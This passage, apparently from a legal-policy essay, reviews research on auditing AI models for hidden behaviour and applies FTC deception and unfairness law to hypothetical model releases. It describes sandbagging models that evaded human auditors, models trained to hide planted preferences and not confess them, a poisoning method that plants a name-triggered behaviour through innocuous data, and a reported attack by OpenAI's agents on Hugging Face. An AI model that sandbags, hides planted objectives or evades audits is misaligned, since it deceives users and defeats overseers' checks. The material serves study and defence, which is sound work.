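The investigators had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two of the five right, still worse than guessing.

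Training on a single correct example of a test question and answer was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. However, it sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could still use this method to remove sandbagging without knowing whether it was there. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one game with a few models cannot give a reliable error rate. They also note that their setup represents a malicious developer, and that behavior that arises by accident may be easier to detect.

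Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made such tests repeatable by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviors, including a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The agent questioned each model, submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and passed if any guess was right.

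The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best extra tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many openings for the model under investigation to continue as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. The gain came mostly from models trained on documents describing their behavior. Among models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

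One of the behaviors had a trigger that ordinary questions could miss. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to claim that it worked there. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model wrote users who said they were from Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue to follow. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version of the model.

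Real audits could produce higher or lower figures. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and more capable ones are now available. But it had been told that every model had something to find, so the test did not measure how often it would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behavior planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than behavior that develops gradually.

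### Training a model to see what it already knows

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test a model for a suspected behavior without searching for its trigger. They briefly train the model on open examples of the behavior, changing only a small, random fraction of its parameters, and observe how readily it learns. A model that already has the behavior should need fewer changes than one that has to learn it from scratch.

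They measure this by dividing the model's score for the behavior after limited training by its score after unrestricted training. A result near 1 means the limited training was almost as effective as the unrestricted training. One experiment used a Qwen model that sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. When they trained 5 percent of the model's adjustable numbers, the result was 0.64 for these false claims. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model.

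The researchers also built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, left out obvious safety warnings. Ten prompting methods could not distinguish these models from well-behaved copies, but limited training did so in all five cases.

An auditor needs examples of the behavior to use this method, so the method can confirm a suspicion but cannot reveal a behavior nobody has thought of. It also does not identify the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not established how often it misses a behavior or raises a false alarm. The auditor must also be able to train the model, which is possible with a downloadable model but not for ordinary users of ChatGPT.

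### Why inspecting the training data may not be enough

Since access to the training data helped so much in the test by Marks and colleagues, a publisher could let an independent auditor inspect its model's training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in this approach. Some training examples have little or no effect by themselves but plant a triggered behavior when a developer mixes them with harmless examples of the same kind.

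In one experiment, the planted behavior was answering in German whenever the user's message included a particular name. A model trained only on the suspicious examples never did this. After the researchers added enough ordinary examples, it answered in German 72 percent of the time when the message included that name, and never when it included other names. None of the training examples contained any German, so a person reading them would have found nothing odd.

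Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary examples provide a contrast. Without them, the training data does not distinguish behavior tied to the name from behavior tied to the task as a whole. An auditor who tests a suspicious batch of data separately could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. The experiments used small models, and the effect also appeared with harmful behavior, though it was weaker. The result is a reason to audit the finished model as well as its data.

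### Detecting a substituted model

Checking whether a company is serving the model it names is a narrower problem, because the tester knows what the answers should look like. Many businesses use models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a provider's computers and receive text in return. A provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model.

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually gave only a family name, such as Gemma. Asking about technical details, such as the model's size, worked less than 5 percent of the time. A system prompt telling the model that it was Llama often made it give the wrong name. ChatGPT can reliably report which model is active only if OpenAI gives it that information.

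Cai and colleagues also trained programs to recognize a model by its writing. The programs were right only about half the time, no better than chance, when distinguishing a model from a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. A statistical comparison of many responses worked better for large models, but it was much less effective when the provider used a different model for only some of the answers.

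*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial substitution. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to calculate how surprising each word-piece, or token, of a response is. Let s be a token's surprisal, which is high if the model considered that token improbable. Let H be the surprisal the model would expect at that point, and σ² its variance. The score for the whole response is

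z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

with the sums running over all its tokens. If a response has a total surprisal of 60, where the model expected 40 with a variance of 25, then z = 20 / 5 = 4.

Honest providers complicate this by choosing different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A higher temperature makes every response somewhat more surprising, whereas substitution makes only some of them stand out. The method therefore finds the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more of these than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

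Using 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in API fees, the method detected when a provider had substituted another model for 10 percent of answers at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9 percent of tests. But in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, it detected no cases at 10 percent and only 7 percent of cases when the provider replaced a quarter of the answers. The method also requires the advertised model's weights. An outsider could use it to check a company that hosts Qwen, but not to check OpenAI's routing, because OpenAI does not publish the weights of GPT-4o or GPT-5.

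Model substitution appears to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 connections from three services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 84 percent of the time through the official API but only about 37 percent through the resellers. Customers could have avoided this authenticity problem by buying access directly from Google.

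Cai and colleagues suggest that providers could use secure hardware to prove which model produced an answer. This would expose a reseller that substituted a different model, and it could have shown ChatGPT's customers when OpenAI switched models. It would not have revealed Composer 2's base model or a trigger in the weights, because the publisher would be running the model it had named.

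## How the Sony and Lenovo rules apply to model releases

Even perfect proof that a provider is running the model it named would establish only authenticity. Sony BMG's discs and Lenovo's laptops were authentic too, which suggests an argument by analogy:

1. Sony BMG and Lenovo sold genuine products, and official origin did not excuse what the companies concealed.
2. A developer that releases an AI model also makes claims about it and can also hide behavior in it.
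3. Nothing about AI models makes official origin a better excuse for them than it was for CDs and laptops.

Official origin therefore does not excuse concealment in a model release. The argument fails without the third premise, which is easy to leave unstated.

### Testing the premises

The first premise rests on settlements, so a court would not have to follow it. The legal tests support it better. Deception depends on what a seller said, implied or left out, and unfairness depends on the injury, whether consumers could avoid it, and the benefits. Neither depends on whether the product is genuine. The case may even be easier to prove when it is, because the seller cannot blame a forger.

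But besides concealing functions, Sony BMG's and Lenovo's software created security holes, and XCP resisted removal. A hidden preference in a chatbot's answers does not create a security hole or resist removal. The FTC's deception charges are the easiest to extend to AI, since the charge about undisclosed copying limits would have applied to XCP even without the rootkit.

The first half of the second premise is plainly true, because developers name their models, publish test scores and describe what the models are for. Researchers have also shown that developers can plant behavior that auditors miss. It is harder to decide which behavior counts as concealed. Buyers of a music CD expected no software at all, whereas people who use a chatbot expect its developer to have shaped the answers in many ways and don't expect a notice about each one. The analogy alone therefore cannot determine which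 changes a developer must disclose.

The third premise is the most disputed. XCP and VisualDiscovery ran on customers' own computers, while a hosted model runs on the developer's. That difference would undermine an unauthorized-access claim like California's, but not a deception charge.

Free speech is a more serious difference, because a chatbot's answers might express an opinion, which a rootkit does not. ICLE, a law and economics research center, argues that the First Amendment protects both the answers and the choices developers make in training. It compares chatbots to search engines. Plaintiffs in one case accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of censoring pro-democracy speech. In 2014, a federal court in New York held that applying a public accommodations law to Baidu would conflict with its editorial discretion.

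Sayyed (2026) is more cautious in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court protected social media companies' choices about which posts to show, but it did not decide whether training a model is a similar choice.

Both ICLE and Sayyed accept that the FTC may act against false factual claims in marketing. A company may have a right to publish a chatbot with a political slant without having a right to advertise it as politically neutral. The argument therefore succeeds in a limited form. Official origin is no defense, but whether a developer did anything wrong depends on what it claimed and what harm followed.

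### The FTC's proposal on hidden objectives

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on it, according to the FTC. President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025, mainly to challenge state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs." The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that a policy statement creates no new legal obligations by itself. It indicates how the agency intends to apply the existing deception test.

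The FTC reasons that AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems try to give users the best output they can. Users therefore reasonably expect that no hidden objective shapes the answers, and a company that secretly trains a model to pursue one misleads them. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices."

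Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the limits of the theory. Hallucinations, or false answers caused by the technology's limitations, would not violate Section 5, although misstating how often they occur might. A company could also avoid liability by disclosing the objective, but a disclosure in its terms of service, or a single notice that later marketing contradicts, would not be enough. The further the behavior departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent the disclosure must be.

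Sayyed thinks the FTC has not shown that companies made the promise it describes. Some of the slogans the FTC quotes, such as "Meet your thinking partner," are puffery, exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. When the words do not clearly imply a claim, the FTC normally needs other evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable people took them to imply it. The FTC's main evidence is that users accept AI answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time. Sayyed replies that this shows that users rely on the answers, but not what they believe about the developer's objectives.

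ICLE adds that the major providers warn users about errors. OpenAI, for example, states that "accuracy will never reach 100%." Such a warning is a good defense to a complaint about an ordinary mistake but a poor one to a complaint about hidden steering, because someone who reads that a model makes mistakes will expect accidents, not errors that the developer chose.

Critics also object to the FTC's choice of examples. Its statement focuses on left-wing objectives and exempts both refusals to produce certain content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. EFF (2026) urged the agency to withdraw the statement, arguing that it would have the commissioners decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. Sayyed would keep the principle but apply it to all objectives. A developer would be liable only if evidence showed that consumers had a specific expectation and that the hidden objective departed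 from it in a way that mattered to them. This version is closest to the Sony BMG and Lenovo cases, where the FTC identified particular facts that the companies had not told buyers.

### Five hypothetical releases

Each release below comes from a US company through its official channel. The table gives the likely strength of each kind of charge.

| Hidden change | Deception | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
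| Weights trained to favor the publisher's products | Strong if the publisher promotes the model for advice | Possible if users overspend |
| A cheaper model served under the same name | Strong | Strong if customers overpay |
| An unnamed base model | Depends on what the publisher said about its origin | Usually weak |
| Insecure code on certain topics, unknown to the publisher | Possible if the publisher advertised secure code | Depends on how carefully it tested |
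| A secret safeguard against misuse or copying | Weak if users know that safeguards exist | Depends on the harm to honest users |

### Favoring the publisher's products

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to recommend the accounting software it sells. The chatbot recommended the software to 20 of every 100 people who asked before the training, and to 60 of every 100 afterward.

If the company promotes the chatbot as a way to choose products, it implies that the recommendations depend on what the user needs. Leaving out the built-in preference makes that claim a half-truth. Lenovo's pop-up is a close parallel, since it offered help finding good prices and omitted what the program did in the background. If the company makes no claim about advice, the FTC would need evidence of what users believed. The FTC could easily show materiality, because a product recommendation is meant to affect what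 people buy.

To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show injury. If the extra 40 people in every 100 each spend $50 more than they would have on an equally good rival, a million users lose $20 million in total. ICLE argues that consumers can compare chatbots and switch, but a biased recommendation looks the same as an honest one, so users have little reason to compare. The company might say that extra sales keep the chatbot cheap, but it could get much of that benefit by labeling the recommendations as advertising.

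The free speech objection is weaker here than for political answers, because a company recommending its own product resembles advertising. If the company publishes the weights, other developers could also build the preference into their products without knowing it.

### A cheaper model under the same name

A provider charges $10 per million tokens for a well-known model but answers a tenth of requests with a model that it sells for $2. A customer who uses a billion tokens a month overpays by $800.

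This case hardly needs the analogy to Sony and Lenovo, because the model's name is an express claim, which the FTC presumes is material, and the claim is false for a tenth of the answers. The injury is financial, and customers cannot easily avoid it because the best statistical test for substitution requires the advertised model's weights. Substitution might help customers if it lowered the price, but they should be able to decide whether to accept it.

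The provider's best defense is that the model's name did not imply a fixed version. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, and customers who choose a product called "latest" should expect changes. A version number or date, however, suggests that the model will stay the same. A contract clause that permits substitution might protect the provider against a contract claim, but the FTC has long held that fine print cannot correct a misleading impression.

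The answer also changes if the provider switches models to protect people in distress. That benefit counts under the unfairness test, but it doesn't explain why the provider would keep the practice secret from all its customers.

### An unnamed base model

A company might further train another developer's model and release it under a new name without mentioning the original. If the company says it trained the model from scratch, that is false. If it calls the product "our new model," the words are arguably true but may suggest that no other company built the base. If it says nothing about the model's origin, that looks like a pure omission and is probably not deceptive.

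Ohlhausen's objection to making sellers disclose everything helps the company here, because many programmers care only whether a coding model works. But others, such as businesses that ban models from certain countries, would care a great deal where it came from, and a seller that targets those customers has to consider what they in particular would understand.

The FTC's unfairness standard is a poor fit unless the base model has a harmful flaw. A product that works as advertised doesn't injure buyers merely because they would have liked to know who made its base model. The FTC would have a much better case if a customer asked about the base model and got a misleading answer.

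### Insecure code that the publisher did not know about

A company could release a coding model without knowing that it writes less secure programs when the request mentions certain political topics. CrowdStrike found an effect like this in DeepSeek-R1.

Neither test requires intent, so a developer's ignorance of a model's behavior does not settle the legal question. Unintended behavior is still not concealment, since developers cannot disclose what they don't know. By contrast, XCP's cloak was wrong partly because First 4 Internet built it to hide things.

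A deception charge would depend on how the developer marketed the model. Companies must have a reasonable basis for factual claims, and Sayyed supports FTC cases against companies that lacked one when they said their AI could replace a lawyer or detect weapons. A developer that advertises "secure code" without testing for security could face the same charge. If it promised nothing about security, the FTC might still argue that grossly hazardous code is unfit for use, but a moderate increase in flaws probably would not support that argument.

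An unfairness charge fits better, based on the Lenovo count about failing to assess the security of preinstalled software. Vulnerable code can expose a customer's own users to attack. The customer could avoid some of this harm by running a security scanner, as many software companies already do, but would not know that certain topics called for extra care. The benefits of release also matter, because no developer can test every topic, and delaying every model until it had done so would harm users far more than it helped them. The charge would therefore depend on whether the company had done reasonable testing.

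A company can't plead ignorance once someone has reported the problem. After a researcher reported the flaw, Lenovo fixed later laptops but left it on those it had already sold. An AI company would repeat that mistake if it quietly corrected its next model and said nothing to users of the current one.

### A secret safeguard

Some safeguards work only if the people they target do not understand them. A developer might train a model to give useless answers to someone who seems to be designing a weapon, or to degrade its answers when a competitor appears to be collecting them to train a copy. Publishing the exact triggers would help these people avoid setting them off.

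Sony BMG could have made a similar argument, since XCP's cloaking protected the three-copy limit, but the FTC banned the cloaking anyway. A good purpose therefore did not justify hiding the software, although hiding it also created a security risk that a hidden trigger does not necessarily create.

A developer can disclose that a safeguard exists without disclosing how to defeat it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, takes this approach to the documents it requires. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a developer may remove details from those documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

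It also matters whether users can tell that a safeguard has been triggered. An honest user who is refused can rephrase the question or go elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately bad answer has no warning. If a model has 10 million honest users and its safeguard wrongly suspects one in 1,000 of them, 10,000 people get worse answers than they paid for, and they can't avoid this injury because they don't know about it. The benefit could outweigh the injury if the safeguard prevents a serious attack, but the injury is much harder to justify if the safeguard only protects the developer from competition.

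The FTC's proposed exemption would cover some of these safeguards, but Sayyed points out that the agency did not derive it from the deception test. A secret safety refusal frustrates the user's purpose just as a secret political objective does. One could defend the exemption by showing that users already expect models to refuse dangerous requests, though they are much less likely to expect false answers.

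### Whether publishers would have to list everything

A model can respond to an unlimited number of prompts, so no publisher could describe all its behavior. A law that required a complete list would in effect ban AI models.

The Sony BMG and Lenovo cases don't imply such a duty. In 2007 the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the FTC to make Sony BMG disclose every file format its discs were limited to, including future ones. The FTC (2007) refused because some formats might not matter to buyers, and listing them would dilute the information that did. A 200-page account of a model's behavior would dilute the important information in the same way.

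Publishers also know what they deliberately trained a model to do, which base model they started from and which model answers a request, so they can disclose these facts without testing every prompt. A reasonable disclosure duty would cover deliberate changes that users would care about but not expect, and serious flaws the publisher knows about. Some cases would still be difficult, and the FTC conceded in its proposal that the exact line of what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw."

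### Models that are free

Sony BMG and Lenovo sold their products, but some models are free to download. A publisher might argue that it has no duty of disclosure when it gives a model away.

However, Section 5 requires only a practice "in or affecting commerce," not a sale. A company may give weights away to attract customers for its paid hosting or improve its reputation, and businesses may build products on them. Laptop owners also paid nothing extra for VisualDiscovery.

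The objection is stronger for a volunteer or a charity. ICLE notes that genuine nonprofits are exempt from the FTC Act, although most AI providers do not qualify. A hobbyist's description of a free model may count as ordinary speech rather than advertising, which would give it more constitutional protection. People who have the weights can also test them, although audits show that testing often fails.

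### What a publisher owes for its supplier's model

Komodia wrote the tool that made VisualDiscovery dangerous, but the FTC charged only Lenovo, the company that dealt with the buyers. A company that builds on another developer's model is in Lenovo's position. Arnold & Porter expects that companies that fine-tune a model for their customers could face enforcement even if they cannot control many of the original model's features.

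The Lenovo complaint suggests that such a company should read the supplier's documentation, look for reported problems and follow up on warnings. It should also test the finished product for the uses it advertises. If it pays for the model, it can ask the supplier to disclose deliberate changes and report new flaws. A company that had done this with Kimi or DeepSeek-R1 would be much better placed than Lenovo was.

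The comparison has limits. Graham extracted Komodia's password in about three hours, so it was fair to expect Lenovo to find the flaw, but trained auditors with far more time have failed to find behavior planted in a model. A developer that downloads free weights also usually has no negotiated contract with the supplier and may not be able to get answers. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a White House budget office memorandum on buying AI, recognizes the same problem and notes that sources closer to the original developer generally have more information.

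So the duty is better understood as a duty to make reasonable inquiries than as a guarantee. A company that inquired carefully but missed a hidden trigger would have a good defense to a charge like Lenovo's Count Three, unlike one that kept selling its supplier's model after learning that it wrote insecure code. A company that cannot get answers from its supplier can at least tell customers which model it used, so that they can investigate it themselves.

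### Federal purchasing rules

In his memorandum, Vought tells federal agencies what to ask for when they buy large language models. The memorandum implements a July 2025 executive order that prohibits developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into the models' outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user." Disclosure can therefore make an otherwise forbidden slant acceptable, as it can under the FTC's proposal.

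Agencies must ask every vendor for:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, risks and test scores
- resources that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the government's principles

An agency may also ask about system prompts, content filters, training outside the United States and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask what fine-tuning, prompts or filters the vendor added. These optional questions would expose several of the hypothetical changes above that the minimum list might miss, provided the vendor knew about them and answered truthfully. The memorandum discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights, so an agency would usually have to rely on the vendor's answers.

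Agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, which gives the rules some force because it helps agencies cancel a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) put the rules into a mandatory policy for its own contracts that May. The memorandum does not require these steps for free open-source models, although agencies are still supposed to review them before use. It also exempts national security systems, and it will expire on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

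These are rules for a customer with unusual bargaining power. They give ordinary users no right to the same information.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to make some public disclosures. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

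A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report covers facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must publish a framework for managing those risks that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

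The list does not include the base model, training objectives or a preference for the publisher's products, so a developer could comply fully and still conceal the first three hypothetical changes. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

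Under § 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025), a large developer can face a penalty for a false statement, a missing report or a failure to follow its own framework. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) goes further. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of the training process, the main design choices and what they designed the model to optimize for. The last item would include a deliberate preference for the publisher's products. Under the Act as originally adopted, the European Commission could begin fining model providers in August 2026.

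The documentation goes to regulators who ask for it. Companies that build on the model get a separate set of information about its capabilities and limits. The public gets only a summary of the training data, so a chatbot user could be unaware of an objective that the developer had fully documented. The Act exempts many free open-source models from the first two duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

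The Act also addresses companies that modify someone else's model. Its drafters wanted these companies' duties to cover only the modification, such as adding the new training data to the existing documentation. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating such a company as a provider if its modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Cursor said Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. If Cursor's own training made up the rest, it used about three times as much as the original, or nine times the threshold. Smaller modifications can also change a model's behavior, but the guidelines would not normally treat the companies that make them as providers.

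A separate part of the Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems. *Recital 29* describes techniques that distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm, including financial harm. The prohibition might cover a chatbot that steered people into ruinous investments, but probably not one that nudged them toward a slightly more expensive accounting program.

### Whether a behavior document is a promise

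Some developers publish documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution states that Anthropic's interests should get no special weight when Claude advises people, except for harm that Claude's conduct might cause the company. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells the company's models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own.

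Whether these are representations depends on the sentence. "We use this document in training" is a factual claim. A sentence about how a model *should* behave is mainly a statement of intention, but it implies that the company is not knowingly training the model to do the opposite. If either company secretly trained its model to favor its own products, its published statement would make the deception charge much stronger, because the FTC would not have to infer a promise from a slogan.

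A statement of intention does not guarantee results. Both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short, and a reasonable reader would not treat one bad answer as proof of a lie. The case is harder when a company knows its model regularly departs from the document but keeps promoting the document without saying so. That could be a half-truth even if the company sincerely wants to fix the problem.

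Few consumers read these documents, which weakens the argument that they affect what people buy. But business customers may study them, and a company can repeat their main points in its advertising. California has already asked a court to hold an AI company to its public assurances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which followed a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The allegations are about monitoring and testing, not a model's answers, and the case concerns state law rather than Section 5.

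Treating every sentence as a binding promise could lead companies to publish vaguer documents, or none. ICLE similarly argues that overbroad enforcement would encourage companies to give consumers less information. Holding companies liable for statements they know to be false would carry less of that risk, since an honest company could avoid liability by correcting the document.

A company might also try to disclose a hidden preference by mentioning it somewhere in such a document. The FTC's approach to license agreements suggests that this would seldom work. A user who has seen advertisements for impartial advice is unlikely to find one contrary sentence among many thousands of words. The company could therefore be held to the document's promises without being protected by its disclosure.
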